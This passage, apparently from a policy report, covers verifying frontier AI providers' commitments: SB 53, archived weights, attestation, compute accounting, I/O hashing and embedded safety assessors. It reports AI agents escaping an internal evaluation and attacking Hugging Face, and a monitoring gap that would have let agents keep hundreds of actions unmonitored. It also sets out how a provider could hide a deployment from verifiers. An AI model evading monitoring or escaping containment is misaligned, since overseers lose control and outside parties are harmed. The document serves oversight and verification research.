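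California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives some published policies legal force. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this group. Customers can't sue over such a breach because the law gives them no private right of action (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

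The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But each developer writes its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define this term. The law doesn't require anyone to approve the change, and it doesn't require the new framework to be as strict as the old one. If the 30 days run from the change, as the wording suggests, the public could learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect.

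The law is stricter about timing when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer must publish a report by the time of release, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. But the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial, whereas the EU's AI Act defines that threshold itself, though vaguely.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". The word is fair, since a company can still abandon them openly if it gives a reason. It can also drop a promise from a voluntary policy without changing the document that the law enforces.

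None of this would help with the bank's promises, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A leaked clinic bill is far below that, so the bank has to rely on its contract and on other laws.

More general laws can also apply to what a company tells the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.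 OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the state wins on the claim about public assurances, companies will have to be more careful about general assurances as well as formal frameworks.

### Old weights, signed policies and access that lapses

Technical measures can make a promise about future versions easier to check, and sometimes harder to break.

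To make it possible to compare each version with a fixed baseline, the provider should store the baseline's weights after it stops serving them, together with the system prompt, filters, settings and inference software. Storing a few hundred gigabytes is cheap, but keeping GPUs ready to serve an old model is expensive, so the provider could load it only for tests. An auditor would first check that the stored files match the digests in the bank's contract.

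If the provider archives the old version, the auditor can ask it new questions, which isn't possible with a file of its old answers, and can recompute an old answer if a customer disputes it. But an archive gives thieves another copy to steal, and the old model's answers may differ slightly on newer chips. To guard against theft, the provider can encrypt the archive and require both its own approval and the auditor's to open it. To limit the differences between chips, it can keep a copy of the old inference software's settings for each type of chip.

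Policies need a similar archive, because a company can rewrite a web page without telling anyone. If the provider signs each version of a policy and puts its digest in a transparency log, a customer who has kept the text can prove that it existed by a certain date. The receipt for each answer could include the digest of the policy in force at the time. Under SB 53, a log entry made when the developer adopts a new framework would help show when the 30 days began, but not that anyone had followed the framework.

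The bank can go further and make access depend on approval. Suppose its gateway gives the assistant a credential for the account database that lasts 24 hours and works only with a private key inside the running TEE. A new version starts with a new key, so it can't use the old credential. To get a new one, it must present an attestation with measurements on the bank's approved list, and the bank adds those measurements only after its tests. If the provider installs the new version before the bank approves it, the assistant can't open any customer's records, even if the bank hasn't noticed the breach.

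This protection creates a risk. If the new version fails its test and the provider then retires the old one, the bank has to approve a version that failed or close the assistant. The contract should require the provider to keep the old version running long enough for a correction and a second test. If the first test takes 10 days, the correction 20 and the second test 10, the bank needs at least 40 days, so the 30 days' notice in the table would be too short.

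The bank also has to decide how to handle emergency fixes that can't wait 10 days for approval. The parties can agree in advance on a narrow exception, such as a stricter filter threshold that takes effect immediately and expires after three days unless the bank approves it. The provider would still have to log the change, and everything else in the measurement would have to stay the same.

### A successor with another name

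Suppose the bank's contract applies its commitments to "every later version of the agreed snapshot". The provider retires the whole line of models and offers a replacement licensed from another company. It gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old snapshot running until the last day. The provider argues that the replacement isn't a later version of anything the bank approved, so the promise about upgrades doesn't apply.

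Attestation could prove that the weights differ, but it could not establish whether the new model counts as a later version. The bank could have avoided the argument by applying the commitments to any model that answers its customers through the service. Anthropic's retention rule still applies when the model moves to another platform, which makes sense because the rule is about what someone could do with the model's capabilities. The bank's promises should apply to the service whichever model it uses, because its customers' records are at risk from any model that can reach them, whoever trained it.

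## Checking a provider that may leave things out

A commitment that covers every model in a service is only useful if whoever checks it knows about every model. Attestation, receipts and attested tests check only what the provider has chosen to show, so they can't rule out a machine or model it never mentioned. The bank can often accept that gap, but a regulator usually can't, and neither can a government that wants to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

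### One public service and one hidden deployment

*Completeness* means that the evidence covers everything that ran. What counts as "everything" depends on the claim. If the claim is that the promised snapshot answered all the bank's requests, the bank can count its requests and check that it has a receipt for each one. If the claim is that the provider uses only models that outside experts have assessed, the evidence must cover every machine the provider has.

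Suppose a provider runs its public service on 10,000 GPUs, all of which pass remote attestation. In another building, its engineers use 500 more to run an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has assessed. The provider tells the regulator that no such model exists. The 10,000 attestation reports are genuine, but they would look the same if the other 500 GPUs didn't exist, so they shouldn't change how likely the regulator thinks a hidden deployment is. Random checks of the provider's records don't help either, because those records leave out the hidden machines.

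The bank is better off than the regulator because the hidden GPUs can't read prompts encrypted to an attested TEE unless the approved software passes them on. The bank's reviewers can look for code that does this. But a provider's internal work can still harm outsiders, as it did in July 2026, when agents from an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks:

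1. Check that the declared models and their outputs came about as claimed.
2. Check that the declared models have the required properties.
3. Check that the known data centres did nothing else.
4. Check that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

Most work on verifying AI services concerns the models a provider declares. Finding out whether the provider has left any out depends on checking data centres and checking chips, which need quite different methods.

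### Counting chips and hours

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, propose starting with tracking chips. They expect this to be easier than finding secret data centers, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, while many small sites can increasingly train a model together.

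In the low-tech version, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. This could begin immediately if governments allowed it. In the high-tech version, servers around the world check roughly where each chip is by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's secret key and answering from somewhere else. This version reveals less about the data centre than an inspection does, but it probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

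The next step is *compute accounting*. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier reruns some of that work in a facility both sides trust not to leak it. The data centre then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

The share of chip-hours a verifier needs to account for depends on the violation it is looking for. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running all month. Five hundred chips aren't much for training a frontier model, but if one copy of a finished model needs eight chips, they can run 62 copies. The provider could therefore hide its whole internal deployment in the unexplained 5%.

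The same problem affects one of Scher and Thiergart's favourite ideas, a limit on how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough for text but not for the updates that chips exchange during training. This would block a large training run but not the hidden deployment, which only has to send and receive text. For rules about models in use, Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, along with close monitoring of everything inside it.

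For an ordinary provider, the easiest evidence to obtain may be a cloud company's billing records. If a provider rents 10,500 GPUs but reports only 10,000, the cloud company can see the difference. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to keep records and verify claims on a regulator's behalf. If the provider owns its data centres, no cloud company has these records.

### Six layers for states that distrust each other

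Baker and colleagues have a harder case in mind, in which each state expects the other to cheat if it can. They propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | One side may distrust the chips' supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
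| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster checks whether the declared work explains it | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a narrow, non-public channel | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
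| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence from people, computers and communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Neither state would accept these checks if they exposed its models. The data from taps and sensors would therefore go to a small cluster that both sides had physically secured, which could report whether the records matched without releasing them. Baker and colleagues also worry that whoever controls the system could abuse it to collect secrets or gain power over rivals. If a verification device can also shut chips down, they want its use to require approval from several parties.

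They expect that any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would compensate for each other's faults. Suppose each layer misses a given violation half the time. If the misses are independent, all six layers miss it only once in 64 cases. But the taps and the sensors both depend on trusted clusters, and whistleblowing and interviews can both fail when only a few loyal people know about the violation. If each of those pairs fails together, the six layers give only four independent chances to catch the violation, and it escapes once in 16 cases.

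The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the three that rely on hardware could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. These judgements come from a working paper that RAND released before formal peer review, based on a literature review, the team's analysis and 18 expert interviews. The proposals concern thousands of chips running for months, so a 500-GPU deployment could fall below the scale they are meant to detect.

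### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

The data centre writes the register of its own chip activity, so it could leave entries out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of traffic that the provider can't edit. A Secure Gateway Device would cover every data link between the data centre and the outside world and hash whatever passes through. The provider keeps the data and the verifier gets only the hashes. The verifier can later pick any hash, and the provider has to produce the matching data and show which declared work it came from.

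Both sides have reasons to distrust such a device. The verifier fears that the provider will hide the results of secret work in ordinary outgoing traffic. The sender can freely choose several values in a packet of data, and can also encode a message in the time between packets. The device therefore replaces the free values with random ones and evens out the timing.

Neither side must be able to choose the random values, so the device gets them from a coin-flip protocol. In the usual version, each side picks a secret number and publishes a hash commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can steer the result because each had to choose a number before seeing the other's.

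The provider fears that the device will send its secrets to the verifier. To prevent this, a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the provider a copy of everything the verifier receives. The splitter has no processor or software for anyone to tamper with. The provider computes the same hashes and checks that nothing else went out. An optical isolator stops the provider from interfering with the verifier's branch. Each side still relies on some processors, but the two sides never have to trust the same one.

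When the verifier challenges a record, the data goes to a separate secure facility that repeats the computation, and the verifier doesn't see the text. As with the bank's stored answers, if 0.1% of records are misreported, a few thousand random challenges will very probably catch it. But here the verifier samples from all the traffic, not just what the provider chose to record.

If the hidden model ran inside such a data centre and its output left by cable, there would be hashes that the provider couldn't explain with any declared work. But the device doesn't directly prevent secret work whose results stay inside, and it doesn't cover undeclared buildings. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that someone else physically guards the data centre against unmonitored connections. So far they have a design, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a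 few months.

Storing the data might be fairly cheap. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token of an answer may travel in its own packaging of about 200 bytes. A 500-token answer then takes up about 100 kilobytes, and ten million such answers a month take up about one terabyte. The greater difficulty is that the provider has to keep the contents of every conversation for as long as it wants to be able to prove compliance.

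That conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), because a provider that deletes the bank's prompts can't answer a challenge about them. If the bank encrypts its prompts to a TEE, the device hashes only ciphertext, and to answer a challenge the provider has to keep the decryption keys that the TEE was supposed to withhold from it. The parties could let the keys work only inside the verification facility, but the stored text would still exist, and a court could ask for it. A state that requires this kind of record is therefore also preventing some customers from having their conversations deleted.

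### How far to trust a readiness rating

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed still needed years of research. They were hopeful anyway, because inspections and other access can often substitute for missing technology. They thought engineers could design and test one type of add-on security processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

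Ansari counts fifteen mechanisms as "currently deployable", but this grade means only that a major provider already uses the underlying commercial technology. The whole mechanism might still not satisfy a regulator.

Ansari assigned these ratings alone, then a second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. They agreed on five. On the other two, both verification mechanisms, the second rater was one step more pessimistic. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. With so few cases, five agreements out of seven are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 29% to 96%.

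The second rater checked only readiness, not Ansari's conclusion that no mechanism is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. That conclusion is still plausible, because Baker et al. and Scher and Thiergart also doubt that current hardware would withstand a determined state.

### Letting outsiders in

If the hardware isn't ready, a verifier can send people to read the code and talk to engineers. They may learn of a deployment that doesn't appear in any report.

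One short exercise suggests that this works. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each had one researcher examining OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The monitor's own statistics could not have revealed such a gap, because they cover only the actions that are monitored.

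Someone from OpenAI accompanied the researchers, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently reveal what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the researchers hadn't verified this.

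METR had also tried assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. Assessing a company is a better way to find internal deployments than assessing a released model. But METR presumably had to rely on each company to identify its most capable models, and it could publish only the private information that the companies approved.

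In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the access of an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* credits Anthropic with the idea but reports that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on it. The four assessors that OpenAI announced in November have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
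|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
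| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

### What the assessors may see and say

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out four questions that Apollo's team of six has four months to investigate: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI provides relevant code, training data, training-run records and access to intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods.

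OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't tell whether OpenAI withheld it for a permitted reason.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The work lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment beyond the cost of computing and on-site equipment. OpenAI approves each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.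 The committee also gets the full, unredacted report.

The right to describe refusals gives readers a partial check on completeness, because they learn that something is missing, though not what. In the July pilot, the researchers couldn't independently disclose even that something was missing.

Conversations with staff are more restricted. If employees who aren't on the approved list approach Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

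Suppose the provider with the 500 hidden GPUs admitted assessors on all these terms. An engineer who uses the hidden model wouldn't be on the approved list, and the assessors would have to tell her employer before discussing the model with her. If she told them about it anyway, they would need the employer's confirmation or their own evidence, which might be in a building outside the agreed scope. If they tested the model, a term like Transluce's would keep the results out of the public report, and the public might learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

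Baker and colleagues considered whistleblowing and interviews the methods closest to ready, and these terms restrict both. OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated grounds involved improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

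### How independent the assessors are

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors published support much of the criticism. Transluce itself wrote that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

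OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It has some reason for caution, since an assessor who learns how a frontier model works could take that knowledge to a rival. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address this risk more directly than a list of approved contacts does. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but without a time limit it would let a company postpone bad news.

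Even an honest, independent assessor can't say much about a company if the assessment's scope is narrow. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a verifier most wants to know. By December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

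A small team can be given more material than it can review. Three outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack during six days on site, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' results as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If an assessor can read only 2% of the records, a complete archive is useful mainly because it prevents the company from choosing which records the assessor reads.

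### Audits that a company can't refuse

OpenAI could have declined to admit any of these assessors. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company that hires a friendly auditor or gives the auditor a narrow task risks its reputation but no legal penalty under the accord.

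California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies, if the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

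This settles who chooses the assessor and whether the company can refuse, but not whether the provider has disclosed everything, because the AI Office can only ask for models it knows about. Ansari cites a legal analysis that the Act covers systems a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but considers the practical duties for such systems undeveloped. The provider with 500 hidden GPUs would therefore take a greater legal risk in Europe than under the accord, but someone would still have to discover the GPUs first. A duty to report the number of chips, with a right to inspect them, would help more with finding hidden GPUs than another right to test models.

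### Whether an assessor may read the bank's prompts

In its contract with the bank, the provider promises that none of its employees will read the bank's prompts. An outside assessor such as Apollo or METR isn't an employee, so the promise as written would let it read them all.

The November assessments focus on training, testing and internal use, so assessors are less likely to come across customers' conversations. But OpenAI's list of available resources includes monitoring systems and training data, and another provider's monitors might hold flagged conversations from a bank. The bank should change the wording to "no person other than the bank's own staff" and ask its provider what assessors can open.

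Under the stricter wording, an assessor can't read any customer traffic, and so can't check whether the provider has left some of it out of its safety reports. The bank could help without showing anyone a conversation by using signed counts, as it would for a leak report. If the bank sent 40,000 requests on Thursday and the provider's monitor signed a count of 31,000, an assessor who has seen only those two numbers can ask what happened to the other 9,000.
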